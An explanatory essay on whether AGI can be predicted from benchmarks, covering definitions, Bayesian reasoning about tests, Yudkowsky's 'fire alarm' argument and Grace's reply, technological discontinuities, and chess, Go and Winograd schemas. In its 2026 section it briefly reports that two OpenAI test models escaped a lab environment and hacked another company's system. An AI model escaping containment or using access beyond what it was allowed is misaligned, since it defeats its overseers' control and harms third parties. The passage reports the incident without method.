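# Can AGI be predicted in advance? Capability tests, black-box training and sudden benchmark gains

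## What it would mean to predict AGI from tests

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work. Companies are trying to build one, and they, along with governments and investors, would like to know beforehand when it is close. The obvious way to find out is to test each new system on harder and harder problems. Whether that can work depends on what people mean by AGI, how developers make the systems, and what a good test result shows.

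### Several definitions, and systems that fit only one

The term AGI "lacks a universal definition", according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-commissioned scientific review. The report says the term typically refers to a future AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. This definition doesn't specify which humans the AI must match, or at what price.

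The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, settles both points in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defines an AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a date of 2050 if they do. A footnote to the same article words the definition differently, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a somewhat higher standard than the 90th percentile.

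In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes on the risks of AI, defines AGI as something that has very large effects on the world in the same sort of way that humanity has, without reference to jobs. Humans figure out how to figure things out, use those methods to learn a great deal more, and then use what they have learned to make powerful artefacts.

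A third definition comes from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

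A system could satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. Full marks from Hendrycks and colleagues would require abilities that well-educated people frequently have, but not the ability to outperform a very good tax lawyer and a very good structural engineer at their own work. A system with only those abilities would be an AGI for them and not for the Forecasting Research Institute. A system that had mastered every desk occupation as people practised it in 2025, at a low enough cost, but never formed a new concept would pass the institute's definition and probably fail Benson-Tilsen's. It is doubtful that such a system could exist, since those occupations include research. Benson-Tilsen also describes a fairly narrow AI that only searches through arrangements of atoms and finds a way to manufacture things with atomic precision. It could transform or end the world without being an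 AGI in his sense, and it would fail the other two definitions as well.

Forecasting sites have the same problem. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that a model could meet the definition of AGI on Metaculus, a site that collects public forecasts, and still be unable to do most remote jobs. However, that definition includes a robotics condition, which makes it harder to meet than some other definitions.

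Forecast dates for AGI can differ by decades depending on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. The report, which language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, also finds that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

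### How developers make a language model, and how they test it

Most of the systems at issue are language models. A language model is a neural network, a program built from layers of simple connected units, with a number called a weight setting the strength of each connection. In pre-training, developers feed the network text and have it predict what comes next. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This is repeated over an enormous body of text, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model with worked examples, human ratings of its answers, or mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second *International AI Safety Report*, the network learns the patterns it uses through this process,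 and no engineer writes them in. The process is called "black-box training" because developers choose the data, the size of the network and what counts as an error, but not the mechanisms that result. Formulas known as scaling laws predict a model's average error from its size, its data or the computing power used to train it, but average error doesn't show which abilities the model will have.

People mostly use benchmarks to learn what a finished model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can compare one system with another, or this year's systems with last year's. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models score above 90% on MMLU, a benchmark of undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. It is easy to read too much into these scores. The questions may have leaked into the training data, which inflates the score. Sarma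 and colleagues say that many leading benchmarks saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to separate them. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well in controlled tests but worse in the messier conditions of real work.

### Tasks that only a general intelligence could do

If only a general intelligence could do some task, passing a benchmark made of that task would show that a system was generally intelligent. AI researchers have long called such tasks *AI-complete*. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, defines the term to mean that solving the problem presupposes a human-level intelligence, and gives as examples seeing and understanding language as well as a human does. The entry adds that all attempts "so far (2003)" have failed because of the amount of context and intelligence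 these problems seem to require. The 1991 edition had the same sentence, with 1991 as the year.

LessWrong's *AI-complete* credits the term to the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo, who modelled it on "NP-complete", an idea from the mathematics of computation. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, whether or not it can find them quickly. ("Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast solver for it could be used to solve every other problem in NP fast. Mathematicians prove this by reduction, an explicit recipe for using a solver of one problem to solve another. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes how such proofs linked thousands of seemingly unrelated problems from physics, biology, industry and logic. Mathematicians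 know that an efficient method for one of these problems would give an efficient method for all of them, although nobody has found one.

A forecaster of AGI would want a proof like that, but researchers accept no such proof for seeing or translating. Yampolskiy makes the most explicit attempt in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*. He imagines a "human oracle", a function that can do whatever any human mind can do. He calls a problem AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and some fast procedure converts every other problem the oracle can solve into it. The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, qualifies because the examiner can ask any question. Chess does not qualify, because a starting position can encode only a little information.

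This proof is rather too easy because it concerns a perfect solver of the Turing test. Such a solver gives a human-level answer to every question anyone might ask, so it is generally intelligent by definition. A real system answers a finite sample of questions, and no reduction shows that a system with a good score on the sample is competent at everything else. Yampolskiy reviews an earlier formal definition under which a problem was hard only if the AI community agreed that it was, and he observes that this amounts to deciding by democratic consensus. In practice, according to LessWrong, people mostly use the word to express how hard a problem feels.

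AI systems can now do much of what the term "AI-complete" once covered. A 1992 encyclopedia of AI, which Yampolskiy cites, listed natural-language understanding as AI-complete. Bengio and colleagues, with evidence up to December 2025, report that most experts agree that AI systems can converse fluently in many languages. They also report that these systems could not yet carry out a multi-day project on their own. Fluent conversation may have been only part of the natural-language problem, but if so, the problem never had a pass mark and nobody could have used it as a test.

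### What a warning test needs

A warning test is a test that, when passed, should raise the estimated probability that AGI will arrive within a stated time. Such tests have been proposed before. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, look for early warning signs of transformative progress in AI. An earlier version of the paper, *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), describes the method, which is to ask experts for milestones, map which of them depend on which, and pick out those that underpin several others.

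Any such test needs an outcome fixed in advance. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises an article whose canaries, or early warning signs, included fully autonomous driving and conversation systems able to answer complex queries. The wording does not settle whether a current chatbot counts, so people can decide afterwards whichever way suits them. Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers tied to observable indicators, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own. That is better, although someone still has to specify which projects and how often the systems must succeed.

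The test must also leave time to act. Only an AGI could pass a truly AI-complete test, so a pass would never be a false alarm, but it would come only once the AGI already existed. An easier test can give earlier warning, but a system that falls short of AGI, perhaps far short, may also pass it.

How much do false alarms matter? The rule for updating a probability on new evidence gives an exact answer:

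odds of AGI soon, after a pass = odds before × (chance of a pass if AGI is near ÷ chance of a pass if it is not)

Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability that AGI is near, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that a system would have a 90% chance of passing the test if it were. If the chance of a pass is 60% even when AGI is far off, the fraction is 1.5 and the probability rises only to about 14%. If that chance is 10%, the fraction is 9 and the probability rises to 50%. The result therefore depends mostly on how often systems pass when AGI is not near. The maker of a smoke detector can measure the equivalent figure, because there have been many fires and many cases of burnt toast. Forecasters of AGI have, as Sarma and colleagues put it, no resolved forecasts for calibration, so they have to get the number from a theory or from judgement.

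So predicting AGI from a test requires some reason, other than a track record, to think that passing the test bears on AGI. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were asked what would change their minds about AI taking over AI research. They named coding ability most often, in eight instances across 22 transcripts that discussed milestones. The link is plausible because AI research consists partly of writing code, but the critics dispute how large that part is and whether AI that could do it would also be able to do the rest.

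People often confuse three kinds of prediction. Predicting a score means naming the number that a system will get on a given benchmark by a given date. Predicting an ability means saying what the system will be able to do outside the benchmark, which requires the benchmark to be a fair sample of that ability. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat success on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient for mastery of a task. Benson-Tilsen explains why the gap between score and ability may be wide for language models. When a person says certain things about an abstract branch of mathematics, a listener can safely infer that the person has a working grasp of the objects involved. He thinks this inference fails for language models because training favours tasks that are short, easy to score and rich in examples. Predicting AGI requires a view about which abilities make up a general intelligence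 and which are still missing. The Forecasting Research Institute put a benchmark question for the end of 2026 and a question about AGI in the same survey. The answers to the benchmark question will be checked within months, but a good result there is not yet evidence of skill at predicting AGI.

### The sceptical argument

The case against predicting AGI from tests has four steps.

1. No theory of intelligence says which tasks require general intelligence. A system may therefore pass any given test by a narrow method, one that carries over to few other tasks. Chess, Go and the Winograd schemas (short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to) try this step, and so does the dispute over whether AGI requires a capacity for new ideas.
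2. Developers make language models by black-box training, and cannot read off from the plan for a model what it will be able to do. The evidence here is what OpenAI managed to predict about GPT-4 before training it, and what it did not.
3. Scores can stay near zero for years and then rise within months, so that a low score is weak evidence that an ability is far away. Abilities that appeared suddenly as models grew bear on this, as do the visual puzzles called ARC-AGI and the record of forecasts about AI in mathematics.
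4. People therefore cannot rely on any present sequence of tests for a warning that leaves time to act. A 2017 essay argued that AGI will have no "fire alarm" of this sort. Steady trends in task length and in combined scores are evidence against the conclusion, and the warning thresholds that developers have set for hacking and AI research are attempts to do without a perfect alarm.

The case against predicting AGI from tests rests mainly on the lack of a theory linking test scores to AGI. Even if forecasters could predict every score exactly, they would still need a reason to connect the scores with AGI. Sudden jumps and black-box training are lesser problems, mainly because they could shorten the lead time. Prediction does not strictly require a theory, however. Sailors had usable tide tables well before Newton explained the tides, and a measure that has tracked broad ability steadily for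 years might serve in the same way. But the tide tables drew on records of many earlier tides, and forecasters have no earlier case of AGI to learn from.

None of this favours a late date over an early one. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind write that it remains unclear how to tell how far AI systems are from matching human cognitive abilities, and that distance may be short. Benson-Tilsen puts the chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years or so at 3% to 10%, with a median around 2075. He objects to people who infer that AGI is near because they see no remaining obstacle, since a bridge does not stand merely because nothing stops it from standing. But he also says that he has "almost no idea" how much more understanding is needed, and allows that the missing ideas could be only a couple of decades off. Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders of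 frontier laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. Not knowing what is missing does not show which forecast is right. It is a reason to spread one's probability over more dates, but choosing the middle of that range takes other evidence.

Benson-Tilsen thinks that when a system achieves an impressive result, people usually conclude only that the system is more general than they had supposed, when they should also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than they had supposed. We can't tell from the score alone how much to revise each belief.

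## The 2017 argument that no event will give agreed warning of AGI

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI, published the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He was answering people who thought AGI was so far off that work on its safety could wait. He argued that they must be waiting for some event that would show AGI to be near, but nobody had said what that event was, and he thought it would never come.

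The essay makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The social claim is that no sign will make it respectable for everyone to act as if AGI were near. The evidential claim is that hardly anyone will be able to tell that AGI is near until very late. Either could be true without the other, since people might have good evidence but be too embarrassed to speak up, or be willing to act but lack evidence.

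### Smoke in a waiting room

The social claim starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. According to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, the experimenters let white smoke in through a vent a few minutes later and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors told to look unconcerned.

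In another version, all three people in the room were real subjects, and someone reported the smoke in only three of eight groups. If each person had been as likely to report it as a student alone, regardless of what the others did, someone would be expected to report it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look panicky over something that may not be an emergency. Each person tries to appear calm while checking how the others are reacting, and sees that they appear calm too. A fire alarm overcomes this by creating common knowledge, meaning everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He can't recall ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire, so he considers an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. People leave anyway because they know that leaving when an alarm sounds won't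 look foolish.

He thinks every sign of AGI will be ambiguous, like the smoke. Someone can always reply that the latest achievement only shows the task was easier than people thought, as many did when computers won at chess. He also asks readers to check why they hesitate by imagining that everyone on Earth put the chance of AGI within some number of years at 50% and agreed on what to do about it. If acting would then feel easy, they were not hesitating because of doubt about the date.

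The experiment's result may not hold in other emergencies. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of real public conflicts in three places. At least one bystander intervened in about 90% of the conflicts, and the chance was highest where there were the most bystanders. This is good evidence that crowds are not passive in general, but weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's argument, because people watching a fight can see that it is a fight, whereas the students could tell themselves that the smoke wasn't really smoke. A bigger crowd also contains more people who might act, so the chance that somebody does can rise even while each person's chance falls.

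### Wright, Fermi and the number of missing pieces

Yudkowsky supports the evidential claim with historical examples. By his account, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a fission chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky interprets Wright's "fifty years" as "I don't see how to do it", so a problem can feel the same whether its solution is two or fifty years away.

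If Wright and Fermi could not foresee their own inventions, other people had less chance of doing so. A technology arrives when the best-informed people in the world can build it, so an average researcher not knowing how is weak evidence about the date. Fermi had changed his mind well before his reactor ran, but people outside the project had no way of knowing why.

How hard researchers find their work doesn't give much warning either. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how far back you had to go before anything the whole field could do with neural networks was something one graduate student could now do in a week. The most common answer was five years. People on serious projects always find the work hard, because nobody pays them to do what has become easy.

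To know that AGI is decades away, someone would have to know which discoveries are missing and how hard each one is to make. Yudkowsky thinks people are unlikely to know this before all the discoveries have been made, and that after the next breakthrough they still won't know how many more they need.

This could happen without anyone reasoning badly. Suppose a twenty-sided die is rolled once a year until it lands on 1, which stands for the event. The expected number of rolls remaining is 20 before every roll, even the last, so a perfect forecaster would say "twenty years" every year until the event happened. That forecast doesn't guarantee nineteen years without the event. The same forecaster would correctly give it a chance of about 10% within two years (1 − 0.95²) and about 40% within ten.

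Research differs from rolling a die when people can see partial progress. If AGI needed ten known components and eight of them existed, forecasts of the time remaining should shorten as each new one arrived. Yudkowsky's claim therefore depends on nobody having such a list. The same gap in theory makes it hard to say what passing a test means.

### 121 years or 44

Yudkowsky suspected that most stated dates for AGI were not based on any model of progress. At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known AI researchers for the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could get AI to do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative replies, one about Winograd schemas.

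His numerical evidence is a survey of 352 researchers who had presented work at two major machine-learning conferences in 2015. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 44 years. Others, chosen at random, estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 121 years.

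An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date given for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 77 years later.

Yudkowsky argues that people asked for an estimate they cannot make will say what sounds respectable. Another possible explanation is the order of the questions. The survey asked the occupations group about four jobs, then about a job they expected to be automated especially late, and then about all jobs. Someone who has just given a late date for one job will naturally give a later one for all jobs.

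On either explanation, the wording and layout of a questionnaire changed the answer by more than 70 years. In the later survey cited in the RAND report, the dates for much the same two ideas are still 69 years apart.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, was first author on the survey Yudkowsky used. In her reply to the essay, Grace (2021) tentatively accepts that people underreact in company because they fear looking frightened. She doubts that alarms solve this problem, or that people are waiting for an alarm.

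She first cites a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm was also ringing, and the people sitting with actors still stayed where they were. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and moved readily once a person in a vest told them to go. She also cites the 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop, in which ten people died, all in the restaurant, where some diners had wanted to finish their meals. She isn't sure how well the evidence supports the social explanation of those deaths.

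She guesses that alarms mostly help by waking people up or reaching those in another part of the building. They also make an unbearable noise, carry the authority of whoever installed them, and give cautious people a reason to act besides their own fear. Most of these effects come in degrees. For example, a worried researcher can cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, which helps a little even if it convinces only a few colleagues.

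Grace then looks at other dangers and finds that people often became concerned without an alarm. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain chemicals were depleting the ozone layer, and national bans followed, but fewer people had presumably been worried enough to investigate before that. Worry about recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) began with a few scientists and grew into the Asilomar conference, though other scientists remained opposed until the end. The bombing of Hiroshima looks most like an alarm, but Japan still had not surrendered three days later. In her account, evidence accumulates, discussion escalates, and a few people speak up early despite the embarrassment.

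I̶n̶ these cases concern grew without an alarm, but that doesn't mean it grew in time.

Grace's own list includes Covid, and she describes worry about it coming in waves, with hardly any agreement at any point. She concedes that this process is not obviously adequate for AI. If concern takes fifteen years to build, it helps only if AGI is more than fifteen years away.

Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. Somebody decided how much smoke should set off a siren and taught others to go outside when they heard it. People could do something similar for AI by agreeing beforehand which result should lead to which action.

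### Are Wright and Fermi typical?

Yudkowsky claims that key technologies "very often" still seem decades away five years before they appear. He supports this with two examples he chose himself, which cannot establish how often it happens.

The closest thing to a systematic check is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially revised in 2020. Its researchers looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose the record was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took 5, so the jump counts as 95 years.

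Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress. The researchers counted 88 such jumps, 39 of them equal to a century or more. Many occurred in trends too patchy for anyone to predict the next point. Only ten events produced a jump that was both a century or more and clearly outside the earlier trend, and 32% of the trends contained such a jump.

Even that figure is roughly an upper bound, because the researchers picked trends in which they expected to find jumps. A related analysis, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, starts from 12 big jumps among 50 technologies. Its author guesses that a stricter check would keep about a third of them, or 4 in 50, and suspects this is still too high.

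Fermi's case is on the list of ten. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that explosives had gone from about half as strong as TNT to about twice as strong, weight for weight, over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as strong as TNT. They were a very unusual technology, because they relied on a newly discovered source of energy, a chain reaction that needs a minimum mass of material, and an enormous budget.

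The Wright brothers' first flight is not among the ten. Airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 contain only one jump of more than ten years, in 1956. But the records begin with that first flight, so they cannot show whether it was a jump itself.

The list includes the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but the Atlantic record was unaffected until one could fly far enough to cross. The first intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump, which Grace thinks an observer could have predicted by watching rocket speeds climb. Observers can therefore predict a sudden jump in one measure by tracking another.

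The study counts jumps in performance, though, while Yudkowsky's claim is about what experts expected. Testing his claim would require a large sample of inventors' forecasts, including those of people who said "fifty years" and were right. Without that sample, "very often" is unproven. But even the best-informed person can be badly wrong shortly before success, which is enough to defeat the inference from "I don't see how to build AGI" to "AGI is decades away". However, the study's two AI trends, chess ratings and image-recognition errors, had no jump worth even ten years of progress.

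### The social claim in 2026

Yudkowsky imagined that in the last years before AGI, the heads of major research groups would still be writing articles against worrying about human extinction. He warned that the details of his scenario were invented, and this one now looks wrong. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI may advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination.

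*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that, the week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked another company's system. The incident was evidence about hacking and control, and only indirectly about how near AGI was, though it looked a little like an alarm.

Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Amodei published an essay in September asking AI companies to slow the rollout of increasingly powerful systems. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. Within two days the Atlantic Council, a Washington foreign-policy institute, had published *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), in which its experts discussed the risk to the human race, among other things.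 People in these circles could evidently raise the subject without much fear of looking silly.

The signatories agreed on rather little. The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that they used the July statement to ask for the ability to slow down, not to call for a pause. Danny Sawyer of Google signed it even though he thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, because he preferred a plan to a panic. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the wording let people sign without believing it was time to slow down or endorsing any particular account of the danger.

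President Trump did not join them. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that he dismissed claims that AI could take over the world and backed continued development, arguing that the United States cannot let China take the lead. His administration has still pressed companies for some controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

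Anthropic has also delayed its next flagship model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in pre-training, to strengthen the company's safeguards. He said no safety incident had caused the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. There is still no agreed plan. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says there are countless proposals, but nobody knows exactly what pacing would look like.

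Grace's account fits these events better than Yudkowsky's. Concern spread through statements, incidents and well-known people changing what they were willing to say, and some action followed, though no single event settled the matter. Yudkowsky's narrower prediction, that no sign short of AGI itself would be unmistakable to everyone, has held so far. The president of the United States is a major exception to any consensus. Whether the response is quick enough depends on how much time is left, which cannot be inferred from the social claim.

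### The evidential claim in 2026

Even people who want to slow AI development need to know how capable AI systems are. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. To do this, somebody has to choose that level and be able to tell when a system is about to reach it.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive still differ widely. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote in his comment on the July statement that leading laboratories are "very close" to AI that exceeds even the best people on almost every metric of intelligence. The laboratory leaders cited in the RAND report expect AGI between about 2027 and 2030.

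The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 depends on its demanding definition of AGI. It also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Together, the two figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and a 50% chance some years later.

Yudkowsky's own argument gives a reason to listen to people who predict that AGI will come early. If progress depends on the best-informed people, the staff of the leading laboratories should see AGI coming before anyone else, and many of them say that something important is close. But their employers benefit when investors believe this. The July statement is also more cautious than some of its signatories, saying that the companies believe they "could be close" to automating AI research and that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict. Wright and Fermi expected success later than it came, but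 that isn't evidence that insiders never expect it too early.

Yudkowsky says that nobody, himself included, can predict AGI in detail. Because forecasters disagree, an outsider has no agreed way of telling which of them, if any, is right. But one of them may still be right for good reasons, so their disagreement doesn't prove his claim.

The disagreement itself is also not a sign that AGI is near. Yudkowsky expected the timing to stay unclear until very close to the end, but on his view it would be just as unclear with thirty years to go. If he is right, such a dispute is about equally likely whether AGI is near or far, so seeing one should not much change the probability of AGI soon. If results on some measure moved forecasters with different starting views towards the same date, that would be evidence against him.

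## Chess, Go and Winograd schemas as tests of general intelligence

More than once, AI researchers have named a task that seemed to need general intelligence, and a program that could do almost nothing else later did it. Nobody had proved that these tasks needed general intelligence. It seemed that a machine would have to think to do them because people do.

### Chess

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote one of the first chess programs in the late 1950s. In 1958 they suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. This was a reasonable guess at the time, because only people could play chess well, and people can do many other things. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years.

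In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought that any program that could would have to be among the "programs of general intelligence", and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. In effect, he thought that chess at the highest level was AI-complete.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which only played chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Deep Blue worked through its possible moves, the possible replies to each, and so on. It scored the positions it reached with a formula that its engineers had based largely on chess books. It then worked backwards to find the move that would leave it best off if Kasparov also played his best.

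The difficulty with this method is the number of positions. Suppose every position offers 35 legal moves, which is about average for chess. Six moves by each side can then lead to about 3.4 billion billion positions. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so checking them all would have taken it more than 500 years. A shortcut called alpha-beta search makes this manageable. Once the program finds one reply that ruins a move, it can drop that move without checking the other replies. In the best case this leaves about 3.7 billion positions, which Deep Blue could have checked in about 18 seconds.

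The Chessprogramming wiki lists Newell and Simon among several people who independently invented alpha-beta search. They helped make a successful chess machine possible, but that machine had little to do with the rest of human thought.

Kasparov was clearly playing in a different way from Deep Blue. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts his speed at two positions a second. *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, notes that Deep Blue couldn't, for example, answer the question "What is checkmate?" or work out whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. Hofstadter himself came to believe that chess doesn't require thought, just as flying doesn't require flapping wings.

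### Go

John McCarthy, another pioneer of AI, observed that chess programs rely on having a limited number of lines of play to follow. Go has far more, with around 250 legal moves in a typical position. Even in the best case, a machine with Deep Blue's speed would need about four weeks for a search equivalent to one that takes 18 seconds in chess. Nobody could write a good formula for scoring a Go position, either. Some people therefore expected computers to master Go only shortly before AGI.

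AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. It still searched through possible moves, but it used neural networks to suggest which moves to look at and to estimate who was winning. The networks learned first from records of human games and then by playing against earlier versions of themselves. In 2017 its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, using the same method for each game.

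Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) write in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that AlphaGo's techniques greatly influenced AI research, and they credit those techniques with later progress at Diplomacy, a game of negotiation. Deep Blue's specialised chess chips had no comparable later use.

In his essay on fire alarms, Yudkowsky therefore concluded that Deep Blue's win mostly showed that chess was easier than people had thought, while AlphaGo's mostly showed that existing techniques could do more than people had thought. He didn't think AlphaGo's win gave a date for AGI, however. If we had watched a thousand Earths go through the same events, he wrote, we might know whether a win at Go reliably comes about ten years before AGI. In March 2026, ten years after AlphaGo's win, there was no system that people generally accepted as an AGI. A general learning method also doesn't necessarily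 produce a general intelligence, since AlphaGo could only play Go.

### Why the first successes disappoint

Yudkowsky argues that many early achievements in AI meant less than people expected because researchers are unsure how much intelligence each task requires. They overestimate some tasks and underestimate others, and the first impressive tasks that machines manage tend to be the ones that researchers overestimated most. If a program did something impressive in 1974, in his view, that was because the task could be done with little intelligence, not because AI was very good in 1974.

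Researchers can overestimate AI progress even if their guesses about task difficulty are right on average. Suppose they think five tasks all require level 10 ability, while the true levels are 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16. When AI reaches level 4, it can do the first task, and the researchers will think it has reached level 10. When it reaches level 7 and can do the second task, they will overestimate it again, but by less.

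The selection argument gets weaker as machines succeed at more tasks on the list. The fourth and fifth tasks were harder than researchers thought, so success at them is stronger evidence of general intelligence than people expected. Selection can explain why chess was a poor sign of AGI, but it gives no reason to dismiss a system that can do everything on a long and varied list.

### A pass changes two beliefs

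Benson-Tilsen advised revising beliefs about the task as well as about the AI. Some invented numbers illustrate how much to revise each. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that AGI is near, meaning that it will arrive within a certain period, and a 20% chance that a narrow method of passing the test exists. If AGI is near, there is a 90% chance that some system will pass. If AGI is not near, the chance of a pass is 60% when a narrow method exists and only 5% when the task requires generality. For simplicity, the example assumes that whether a narrow method exists doesn't depend on how near AGI is.

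In 1,000 imaginary cases, the results would be as follows.

| Situation | Cases | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| AGI near, narrow method exists | 20 | 18 |
| AGI near, no narrow method | 80 | 72 |
| AGI not near, narrow method exists | 180 | 108 |
| AGI not near, no narrow method | 720 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 234 |

Of the 234 cases with a pass, AGI is near in 90 and a narrow method exists in 126. A pass therefore raises the probability that AGI is near from 10% to about 38%, and the probability that a narrow method exists from 20% to about 54%.

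If a proof had ruled out a narrow method beforehand, only the second and fourth rows would apply, and a pass would raise the probability of AGI to 67%. If people learn after the pass that a narrow method exists, only the first and third rows apply, and the probability is 14%, hardly more than at the start. Finding out how a system passed can matter as much as the pass itself. This was easy for Deep Blue because its engineers had designed the method and could explain it. It is much harder for a neural network, whose mechanisms develop during training.

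### Pronouns instead of board games

Most people are bad at chess and Go, but that doesn't make them less intelligent. The next test used something that almost everyone does without noticing, which is working out what a pronoun refers to. In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed testing machines on pairs of sentences that he called Winograd schemas. The best-known pair begins with "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase.

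Winograd schemas are named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis has a sentence about councillors who refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" refers to the demonstrators instead of the councillors. To see why, a reader seems to need knowledge of councils and protests that the sentence doesn't provide.

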